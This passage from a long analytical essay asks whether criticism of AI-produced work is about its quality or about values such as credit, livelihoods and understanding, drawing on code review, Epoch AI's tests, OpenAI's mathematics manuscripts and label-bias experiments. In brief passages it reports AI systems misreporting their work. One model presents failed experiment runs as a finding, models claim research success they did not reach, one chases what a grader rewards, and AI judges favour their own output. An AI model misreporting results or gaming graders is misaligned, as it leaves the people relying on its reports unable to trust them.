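The biggest drop was for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Automated tests rarely cover everything a program does, so a reviewer who accepts a refactoring is partly trusting its author to have thought about the rest. The reviewer can't take that for granted when AI wrote the code. Trust in security-sensitive code could drop very little, because few respondents would accept such code without an explanation even if a person wrote it.

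These gaps probably overstate the effect of the label. Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper bounds because the question about AI always came second and was specifically about "human" explanation. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour without seeing actual code.

Their other answers suggest that they would accept AI code from someone who had checked it. Their most common extra requirements were that the code pass its tests before they looked at it (67%) and that it come with a clear description (57%). Only 13% said that they now review AI-written changes last. The most common reason for postponing a review was a vague, generic AI-written description. About a quarter of those who gave a substantive written answer said that reviewing AI work was little different from ordinary reviewing, or even smoother, when a trusted person vouched for it. A reviewer who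 simply disliked AI would have little reason to care how well someone had described the code, though people may present themselves as fairer than they are.

Some of the harm falls on beginners. Reviewers used to explain their objections at length so that new contributors would learn, but 28% of the substantive comments described a shift towards blunter, checklist-like replies to AI-written code. One reviewer had stopped writing long educational comments on anything that looked like unedited AI output. A beginner who wrote all her own code could also lose that teaching if her code looks AI-generated.

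Reviewers' behavior also provides some evidence. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code. The difference is fairly modest, so much of the extra burden may come from the number of submissions rather than the difficulty of each one. But rounds can vary widely in length, and the figure doesn't measure how long they took.

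### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Maintainers deal with strangers, many of them careless, so their experience may not reflect what AI can do for people who use it properly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models under much better conditions. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first full round, in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks taken from Epoch's own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

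Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models did best relative to people at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

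A score of 82% is the share of Epoch's requirements that the work met, and the unmet requirements can be the ones that matter. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have been misled, because the error could be discovered only by checking how the experiment was set up.

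When the models did research in November, they repeatedly reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, according to Hong. That bias makes it harder to solve the review problem by having AI do the reviewing. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes research by Jinming Yang and colleagues on 20 models, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more. AI can still help with part of the reviewing. Some of the reviewers who answered Rahman and colleagues let an AI model catch common mistakes before looking at the design themselves.

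Epoch's headline result slightly understates AI's ability, because the test leaves out work that AI already does well. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. "None on any task" therefore covers only the tasks that remained, at one organisation with demanding standards. The result is still strong evidence for the quality explanation, because Epoch's staff judged the work against requirements they also apply to people, and they began using AI for a task once it could do it.

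### A physics paper that passed peer review

Scientific journals also depend on experts who volunteer to check other people's work. The physicist Steve Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published an article of his based on original work by GPT-5. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, eventually concluded that the article was wrong, and warned that science would soon be full of papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who has long criticised theoretical physics, called the paper nonsense in his blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* and feared that a "tsunami of slop" would bury the field.

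In the comments, a reader signing as Sabine thought "nonsense" was too harsh and said it wasn't what Oppenheim had meant. In her experience, GPT's paid version had gone from useless to mostly correct at physics within a year, though it lacked originality and tended to guess at mathematics instead of doing the calculations. Another commenter, Lars, replied that the paper claimed to show one thing but used criteria for showing something else. He considered any sound physics along the way irrelevant.

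Sabine admitted that she hadn't read the paper in detail, and she defended the model more than the paper. She didn't address the specific error that Lars described. Based on what each of them said, the critics have the better argument about this paper.

It's less clear how much of the blame belongs to AI. Hsu put his name to the article, and the journal's referees accepted it. Woit himself thinks that theoretical physics had no way of suppressing worthless papers even before AI, which suggests that a person could have published something just as bad without it. Sabine hoped that a flood of automated papers would finally shame journals into rejecting such work, but Woit doubted it. But AI does let one person write more of these papers, so someone like Oppenheim has to spend more hours on them.

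Woit also pointed out that Hsu is now an AI entrepreneur who benefits if people believe AI can do theoretical physics. That is a reason to check the article carefully, but it doesn't make the physics wrong. Oppenheim doesn't fit the usual account of critics as biased against AI, since he called the pace of AI's development "incredibly exciting" in the same passage.

### Complaints that have gone out of date

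Defenders of AI reply that much of this evidence is old. The programmers had all written their posts by late September 2025, before most or all of the improvement Kronis noticed in AI programming. GPT-5 is also several generations behind the current models.

AI has improved greatly since then. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often human judges find their work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts also show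 that AI can do first-rate work. People who still say that AI can't write working code or do serious physics are describing earlier models.

People also notice bad AI work more than good AI work. In the posts that Baltes and colleagues collected, reviewers recognised AI code by signs such as emojis in the comments and wordy explanations. If someone had used AI carefully and removed those signs, reviewers would probably have thought a person wrote the code. Complaints about slop therefore come from a skewed sample, which can lead people to conclude that all AI work is bad.

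This reply is effective against the claim that AI work is bad in general, but it is less help to a maintainer with thirty pull requests to read. If some are excellent and others worthless, and all look equally polished, she still has to read all thirty. The work people send her also may not come from the best model or from anyone who used it carefully.

### Complaints that still hold

Some complaints apply even to the newest models, including that they solve hard problems but misjudge what the user wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, credits GPT-6.2 Astra with very high intelligence but "very low wisdom". He says it is good at producing what an automated grader will reward, which may not be what the user asked for. Most of the feedback he saw was negative. When the model was released, Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do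 on making its models nice to work with. The problem varies between models. Anthropic's testers praised the Claude models released that month for understanding what users intended, although Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish.

Critics also complain that long projects can go badly wrong without supervision. Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, gave GPT-6 Astra a weekend to build a new version of the programming language Python and left it to organise the work itself. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had produced a lot of code but "absolutely nothing of value". This was one very ambitious project, and Ronacher had deliberately not intervened. Kronis, who has a Claude model write most of the code but supervises it closely, gets useful results. Together, the two cases suggest that a good deal of the quality still depends on the person in charge.

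AI systems also give unreliable accounts of their own success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which recent models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The comparison so far involves only one paper, but people who receive AI work often have little except the AI's own description to judge it by.

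None of these critics wants AI to fail. Ronacher calls Astra "absolutely impressive", Mowshowitz recommends it for suitable tasks, and Epoch's researchers expect to hand over more of their work as models improve. Their criticisms are hard to explain as resentment of AI, and they overlap heavily with what angrier critics say.

Better models may not make AI work much easier to check, because their remaining mistakes are harder to find. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 office tasks, of which the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3%. Weaker models overlooked files or produced something unusable, which a reader would notice at once. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person could catch only by comparing several sources. A reader can reject a report within a minute if the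 first page has an obvious blunder. If the report has one wrong figure on page nine, she has to check every figure to find it, and she has to do the same for a report with no mistakes.

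## The case that quality is not the main objection

Many critics of AI work would still object to that report if someone checked every figure free of charge and found no mistakes. They complain about how companies built the systems, who loses money because of them, or the lack of a human author, and correct figures don't answer those complaints. Mathematics is a good place to examine them because a computer can check a proof step by step, so both sides can agree that a piece of AI work is correct and still argue about it.

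### Consent, lost livelihoods and company power

AI companies trained their systems on books, pictures, code and research papers, mostly without asking the people who made them. When Richardson (2026) argued in *In the AI era, the human struggle* that unaided effort could no longer be the point of research, one scholar asked in the comments, "why would I want to use words stolen from other researchers?" This objection is to how the words were obtained, so it would apply even if they were excellent.

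Chu, a graduate student in mathematics at Caltech, makes a fuller case in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*. Chu argues that mathematicians published their work expecting it to belong to humanity, and that companies then used it to build private products that threaten mathematicians' jobs. This argument can survive the objection that people also learn from each other's papers without asking, because a student who learns from a paper may go on to teach others, while a company may sell something that replaces the paper's author. But this makes competition the real complaint, and permission wouldn't settle it, since a company that paid for every paper could still put people out of work.

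In *Mathematicians need to act*, Chu gives a personal example of that competition. Chu had a promising strategy for proving a new result. Another mathematician would need three to six months and about 70 pages to write it up, and colleagues would think it bad manners to try. A frontier model might do it for about $200. This threat exists only because the models are good at mathematics, and it gives Chu a reason to keep the idea secret in a field where people normally discuss unfinished work and post their papers for free.

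Chu also objects to the power of AI companies, which gain money and political influence whenever their systems prove something important. "The more important the theorem, the worse the impact," Chu writes. On this view, a correct proof of a famous conjecture does more harm than a useless proof.

All of these objections get stronger as AI improves. An illustrator whose pictures were used to train an image generator loses few commissions to it while it draws hands with seven fingers, but she may lose many once its pictures are as good as hers. Better models should therefore make critics more hostile if their main complaint is about jobs and power, and less hostile if it is about quality.

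### Artworks as performances

Some people would object even if the companies had paid everyone and nobody had lost a job. They think a work is worth having partly because somebody made it. Philosophers developed the arguments for and against this view long before generative AI, while trying to explain what is wrong with forgery.

Denis Dutton argued in "Artistic Crimes" (1979) that every artwork is the end point of a performance, in which a person solves problems and overcomes obstacles with the materials available. Someone who admires the work is partly admiring that achievement. Dutton imagined a listener who is thrilled by the speed of a piano recording, then learns that engineers sped it up. The sound hasn't changed, but the listener was admiring the pianist's playing, and nobody played that fast. Forgers misrepresent their achievements too. A modern painter who produces a convincing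 Vermeer may be highly skilled, but he didn't have to invent Vermeer's way of painting light.

The argument also applies to AI. A work's value depends partly on what its maker achieved, and that depends on what the maker had to do. Painting a portrait takes skills that typing a request for one doesn't. So a painted portrait and an AI-generated one can differ in value even if they look exactly alike.

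This is a much better argument against passing AI work off as human than against AI work in general. A picture openly labelled as AI-made doesn't misrepresent anyone's achievement. Under Dutton's theory, viewers would look for the achievement behind it, perhaps the user's choice of subject or patience in rejecting 200 bad versions, much as they judge a photographer by different standards from a painter. Many AI pictures may involve little achievement.

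The main reply came before Dutton's essay, when Alfred Lessing argued in "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965) that a picture's beauty depends on what people can see in it, so news about its origin can't make it less beautiful. Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers fooled leading experts in the 1930s, and the paintings looked the same after he confessed. According to Lessing, the problem with a forgery is that it lacks originality, which is a fact about art history, because Vermeer painted that way first.

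Lessing is right that a picture's colours and composition don't get worse when people learn its origin, but Dutton is also right that people often want more from art than that. Someone can consistently think an AI picture is beautiful and not want it on her wall. She would be making a mistake if she began to see clumsy brushwork only after learning where the picture came from. Psychologists can measure how much higher people rate a work when they imagine more effort went into it, but that won't show whether effort ought to count.

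Richardson agrees with Lessing about research. He argues that if a contribution is sound and properly sourced, it doesn't matter how someone produced it, just as nobody would dispute a cancer diagnosis because an algorithm helped to read the scan. The argument works well for a scan, because the patient only wants to know whether there is a tumour. Mathematicians disagree about whether a proof, similarly, matters only for showing that a theorem is true.

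### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased model produced them. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026) and published solutions or partial progress on roughly 9% of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

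The release also included proofs written in Lean, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Lean is a programming language in which the computer rejects a proof unless each step follows from earlier ones. A computer-checked proof still needs some human attention because the software can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, as Collas (2026) points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

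OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 papers, repairing proofs, correcting statements and updating a citation, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw any paper it could not fix.

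Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, about 0.4%, but nobody can read 722 papers in a day, so that rate is weak evidence about how many of the others are wrong.

Correct papers can still be badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper that solved one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". This is a complaint about quality, and better writing would fix it. OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases.

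The harshest response came from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which concerned mathematicians had founded a month earlier, and it was not about bad writing. In *Statements* (2026), the AHM wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", called the release "a demonstration of power", and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, republished the *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) as a guest post on his blog.

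OpenAI said it drew on recommendations from an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study when deciding how to release the results. AHM replied that the same group had begun its advice by telling AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models. These statements can both be true, since OpenAI could have followed the advice on how to publish results while ignoring the advice not to produce them this way.

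### What mathematicians still object to

Many of these critics think that a correct proof is only part of what mathematics is for. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, the field's highest prize, in 1982, wrote in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" that "what we are producing is human understanding." He compared measuring progress in theorems to printing out the first 10,000 prime numbers. Collas, who quotes him, calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and understanding its product. AI makes theorems much easier to produce, but people still need years to read them, explain them and teach them to the next generation.

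Thurston had learned this partly from his own success. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of major results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that few people could follow. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject because they thought he was finishing it. He later took more care to help others understand his methods. Since a human mathematician's results had this effect, the worry that a rapid series of results can drive people out of a field isn't just prejudice against machines.

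Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, expressed a similar view in a declaration on 11 September 2026. Earlier that week, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the medallists saw a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days.

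The medallists began by acknowledging that AI had solved important open problems, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). They argued that famous problems are useful mainly because of what people discover while trying to solve them. A solution usually brings new methods, which others simplify over years or decades until students can learn them. Companies that rush to announce solutions skip much of this. They also use up problems that would have trained students and leave too little time to find and cite earlier work.

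People can accept a theorem and still dispute who deserves credit for it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, Information Age reports. A milder dispute had already arisen over *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI announced in August. One of its results showed that there is a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that cannot be approximated in a certain way by finite ones. Chu says that the proof relied heavily on work by Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, and that press coverage played this down.

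In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio said that OpenAI should have to meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for its results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

The Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians wrote before the medallists' protest, is more moderate. It asks mathematicians to help explain AI-assisted results to the public, and Collas credits OpenAI with following it in August by declining to claim human authorship. But he adds that the manuscript named nobody, so readers with questions had no author to write to. Chu finds the declaration sensible but too weak.

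Vladimir Lazić, a mathematician at Saarland University, refuses to use AI in any of his work. In *Where I Stand on AI*, Lazić (2026) objects most strongly to papers that are labelled "AI generated, human verified" and list a person as the author. He imagines a professor who gives a problem to a doctoral student, receives a solution months later, tidies the text and publishes it alone as "student generated, professor verified". Everyone would call that misconduct. Lazić thinks someone who only typed a prompt has no better claim to be the author than the professor does.

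The comparison to a professor who takes credit for a student's work shows that the prompter didn't earn the credit, but the professor also wrongs the student who did. If AI isn't owed credit, the prompter wrongs nobody in that way, and a label such as "proved by an AI system" would stop the prompter from taking unearned credit. Lazić also objects that giving up any skill makes people less human, which no label would address. He compares it to sacrificing an arm to give the person next door an extra leg.

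Michael Harris, who has criticised the mechanization of mathematics for years, is also concerned with the activity of doing mathematics. In *Knowledge Collapse*, he recalls that the mathematician Stefaan Vaes told the Queen of Belgium that mathematicians chose their profession "because we like it". He describes research as one of the few remaining kinds of unalienated labour, or work that people do freely and for its own sake. Even a machine that proved every theorem perfectly would do nothing to preserve this kind of work.

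In Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*, Harris also wrote about a conference in Utah in August 2026. Some people there wanted total opposition to AI, and others wanted a moratorium. The four colleagues he had lunch with one day all paid for AI services and used them in moderation. He judged that almost everyone hated the AI industry, whatever they thought of the technology. People who agree with Harris are probably more likely to seek him out, but the lunch suggests that mathematicians can use AI and still dislike the companies that make it.

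### Mathematicians who welcome the results

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that understanding is what makes mathematics valuable, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed, as when mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols and later to computer-assisted proofs. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested, so Nguyen sees no reason to refuse a machine's proof once a computer has checked it.

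This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a theorem is useless until she understands its proof. Nguyen's other comparison is weaker. He notes that determining longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and that nobody misses the old methods now that we have GPS. But sailors wanted to know where they were, and GPS gives them that. If Thurston is right, mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and a machine that only confirms the theorem doesn't help them do so.

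Nguyen also thinks mathematicians should be curious about what they can learn from AI results. If a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, he says, that is itself a discovery. He expects people to work together on interpreting machine proofs, which may force them to decide what is worth understanding. Something like this happened after July's AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about systems of polynomials. Collas reports that the conversation soon turned to what the counterexample revealed about the conjecture.

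Others questioned whether understanding was the whole purpose of mathematics. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he objected to its claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. He thinks some mathematicians want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others want to understand and value problems because they help with that. To Gowers, the declaration seemed to imply that mathematicians like him had the wrong temperament.

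That is a serious problem for anyone who uses Thurston's view to speak for the whole profession. A mathematician who has wanted for 30 years to know whether a conjecture is true gets what she wanted when a machine settles it. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* quotes Gowers calling the August results "extraordinarily impressive". One of them settled a question he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. The question was in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in large structures.

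Gowers is enthusiastic about AI, but he agrees that mathematics is in crisis, and he remembers how much he learned as a boy from failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has never paid him. His group in Cambridge was studying how people find proofs in order to get computers to do the same, and OpenAI's success removed one of the main reasons for that research.

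Some mathematicians welcome AI as a way to check their work. A commenter on Harris's post, who identified as a mathematician working on AI at Google, said that almost every long paper contains serious mistakes and that models now catch many of the commenter's own mistakes. If that's roughly right, AI can make human mathematics more reliable whether or not anyone uses it to prove theorems.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding matters more than results but thinks the medallists are too easy on their own profession. Universities hire and promote people by counting papers. Doğan finds it strange that mathematicians rewarded output for decades and now blame machines for being very good at producing it.

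Mathematicians were also debating the worth of computer proofs before chatbots could do research, for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. In *Varieties of Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2023) examined four developments in discrete geometry that relied on computers in different ways, and contrasted the deep conceptual understanding that mathematicians usually prize with the kinds they get from computation.

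### When a value becomes a claim about the work

Motivated reasoning is possible only on questions that evidence bears on. Whether mathematicians should protect human understanding even if that means fewer theorems is a question of values, and Chu's essay clearly objects to AI on those grounds. Chu says the strongest rebuttal is that avoiding AI tools would slow mathematics down, accepts that it would, and argues that there are "compelling reasons to refrain from using them anyway". Someone who was distorting the evidence would be unlikely to concede that point.

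In the earlier essay, Chu considered whether this reaction was just a bias in favour of humans and concluded that it was rational. That doesn't prove much, since biased people usually think their reactions are rational. The concession about progress is better evidence because Chu had something to lose by making it.

Arguments from values still rely on factual claims. Chu predicts that if people could ask an oracle any mathematical question, they would understand less mathematics, because fewer of them would bother to learn it. This could be wrong. The response to the Jacobian counterexample is slight evidence against it, and Thurston's experience with foliations is slight evidence for it. A critic who accepted only the evidence from foliations would be engaging in motivated reasoning, even if she sincerely valued understanding.

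Lazić does go beyond values and make doubtful claims about the work. He begins with principles about authorship and human skill, then tells mathematicians who use AI that "no one is interested in your AI-generated results". That claim is part of a prediction about their careers, but his own essay contains evidence against it. He mocks a text that tried to "digest" an AI-generated counterexample, and his reference list shows that the text appeared on Tao's blog. Gowers attended talks about the non-sofic group. Lazić may believe that nobody should be interested, but some leading mathematicians are.

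AHM's statement is harder to classify. The association rejected "OpenAI's assertion that this release advances our subject" one day after the release, before anyone could have read most of the papers. If AHM meant that the theorems were wrong or trivial, it had no basis for saying so about all 722, and the computer-checked proofs of open problems are evidence against that claim. But in the same paragraph, AHM says that mathematicians have their own vision of progress. If it meant that a pile of papers nobody understands isn't progress, it was stating a value, and reading more of the papers wouldn't have changed its mind. A journalist who paraphrased the statement as "mathematicians say the results are worthless" would be attributing a factual claim to AHM that it may not have intended.

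The timing of the protests supports the view that quality wasn't the main complaint, because mathematicians became more hostile as AI's work got better. Collas says that a year earlier, AI models had behaved like badly educated students. Lazić mostly ignored AI until May 2026 because he thought the problems it solved were unimportant. Tao was publicly optimistic for years and became much more worried as the companies raced to build more powerful systems.

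People who suspect motivated reasoning would have predicted the same timing, since a machine that can do someone's job is more threatening than one that can't. So we can't tell from the timing whether a particular mathematician is defending a value or a career, and many are probably defending both.

Richardson describes a discussion in which the two seem to have become mixed up. He was on a panel about AI with business school academics, who worried when they heard that journals were receiving far more submissions. They visibly relaxed on hearing that the AI-assisted papers were often poor. When someone pointed out that careful experts could use AI to produce very good papers, they began to defend the value of intellectual struggle. Richardson helps to run a programme that promotes AI to executives, and his is the only account of the meeting. But if he judged their reactions correctly, some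 of these academics wanted the papers to be bad, which people who object to AI work regardless of its quality have no need to want.

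## Whether people rate identical creative work lower when told AI made it

Richardson had to guess what his fellow panellists wanted. Experiments that present identical work with different labels need less guesswork, and researchers have run them with stories, paintings, songs and news articles. The AI label usually lowers ratings, but mostly by a small amount, and sometimes by too little to detect.

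### Queneau against GPT-4

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used 30 pairs of passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4, that told the same story in the same style. The human passages came from Barbara Wright's English translation of *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one dull anecdote 99 times, in styles that include a dream, a sonnet and an abusive tone. In the anecdote, a passenger has an argument on a bus and later gets fashion advice from a friend. Haverals and Martin gave GPT-4 the plainest version and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. They did not try to pick out GPT-4's best work.

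Haverals and Martin recruited 556 people, who each read five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the intended style. One randomly chosen group saw the passages labelled only A and B. Another saw correct labels, with one passage credited to Queneau and his translator and the other to GPT-4. The third group saw the same labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's. They also gave the task to 13 AI models. The table shows how often each set of judges chose the passage GPT-4 wrote.

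| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The last column is their measure of bias. For people it is 61.5 minus 47.8, or 13.7 percentage points, which means the labels changed roughly one choice in seven. Both groups read the same passages, so any difference in quality between Queneau and GPT-4 cancels out, and the measure would be close to zero if readers had ignored the labels.

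Swapping the labels has a bigger effect than adding them, though. Compared with the group that saw no labels, GPT-4's share was 7.5 points lower with correct labels and 6.2 points higher with swapped ones, a difference of 13.7 points between the two. The 7.5-point drop is a better guide to the effect of honest disclosure, since few publishers swap labels.

Without labels, readers slightly preferred GPT-4's passages, by a margin too large to put down to chance. They were choosing the closer match to a named style, and GPT-4 tended to write a straightforward version where Queneau experimented, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 is the better writer. Readers who knew which passage was which had no such preference. They also decided faster, in about 90 seconds rather than 116, which is consistent with some of them using the label as a shortcut. This is good evidence for the charge that AI's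 critics apply a double standard.

However, some of the 13.7 points may be respect for Queneau in particular, since a label that names an author and a translator suggests published literature. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found much the same bias, but they used only AI judges. Nobody knows how much of the human readers' bias would remain with the plain labels.

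Readers also seem to have relied less on the label when they could check the work. One exercise was a lipogram, in this case a text written without the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine "e"s. Only 6 of 33 people chose it when it was labeled as Queneau's, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled as GPT-4's. Groups this small can differ a lot by chance, but there is no sign that people forgave the mistakes because they thought a human had made them.

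### Why the AI judges were more biased

The AI judges chose the faulty lipogram 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. One model's explanation described it as "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". Overall, the labels affected the AI judges' choices about two and a half times as much as people's, and each of the 13 models was more biased than the human average. In a larger experiment, where 14 models judged passages written by all 14, the bias was 25.8 points.

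Unlike the human readers, the models had to explain their choices. Their explanations often treated the same feature as a merit or a fault depending on the label. With correct labels, GPT-4o Mini praised the "imaginative setting" of Queneau's science-fiction version, which has a flying saucer and invented alien words. With the labels swapped, it criticized the same passage for drifting into the absurd.

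Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations to find out how common this was. In each pair, one model discussed the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in about a third of the pairs. When it appealed to rule-following both times, it used the argument to favour a different passage in 30% of cases. It did this with arguments about clarity in only 9% of cases, so those arguments depended more on the text. When the model switched which passage an argument favoured, it nearly always switched to the one labelled as human.

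The AI judges called the same spelling authentic in one poem and exaggerated in another because of the name underneath, which is what the accusation of motivated reasoning describes. But they wrote their reasons after choosing, so those reasons may not explain even the models' own choices. They also don't show that the 556 people thought the same way.

Haverals and Martin suggest two causes. Models learn from human writing, in which the word "AI" probably often appears near criticism, so the label may prompt them to criticise. Companies then train the models further on people's ratings of their answers, which may teach them to defer to anything human. The experiments didn't test either explanation, and they used models from 2025 or earlier.

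This bias needn't conflict with Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work. In the 14-model experiment, the judges chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels and 39.9% of the time with correct labels. AI judges can apparently favour AI writing and still choose it less often when told that AI wrote it.

The label affected language models more than human readers, even though models have no jobs to lose. So a label can lower a judgement through learned association alone, and a similar drop among people doesn't show that they fear for their jobs. Some of the people the models learned the association from may have had that fear, but a reader can also pick up a low opinion of AI writing from others without having any stake in the matter.

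### How much a story loses

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments on fiction and poetry. They ran 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, mostly using writing by ChatGPT, and told some readers that a person had written it. About 27,000 people took part, and disclosing AI use lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. A 6.2% drop would lower a story's score from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

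That drop is modest, but the researchers couldn't reliably reduce it by changing the story's point of view, describing the AI in more human terms, or presenting the work as a collaboration. In one experiment, the AI label also lowered ratings of prize-winning stories by human writers. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that readers were just as harsh when a person had supposedly used AI as a tool.

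Fame may not protect artists either. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI* describes a music experiment in which the film composer Hans Zimmer's reputation suffered when people believed he had used AI. They assumed, though, that he had relied on it less than another composer would.

The best-known kind of counter-evidence is a null result, where an experiment looks for an effect and doesn't find one. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words. Each reader saw one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody. They predicted an AI penalty, and registered their predictions and analysis in advance so they couldn't choose a favourable method after seeing the data.

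The study found no clear evidence that people rated the story lower when it carried Claude's name. On a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the story averaged 4.72 under the human name and 4.52 under Claude's. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance in a sample of 254 people, of whom 77 saw the human name, 83 saw Claude's and 94 saw no author.

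For the same reason, the experiment could easily have missed a real penalty. Todasco and Cesare say that it could detect medium effects but not effects as small as those they observed. With groups of 77 and 83 and ratings this spread out, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.6 points. A 6.2% drop from 4.72 is only about 0.3 points, which an experiment this size would miss about three times in four. Detecting a gap that small reliably would take around 370 readers in each group.

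The gap they observed was 0.2 points, or about 4%, in the direction Raj and colleagues would have predicted, so the two sets of results don't really conflict. The small experiment makes a large penalty for short fiction unlikely, but it can't distinguish a 6% penalty from none.

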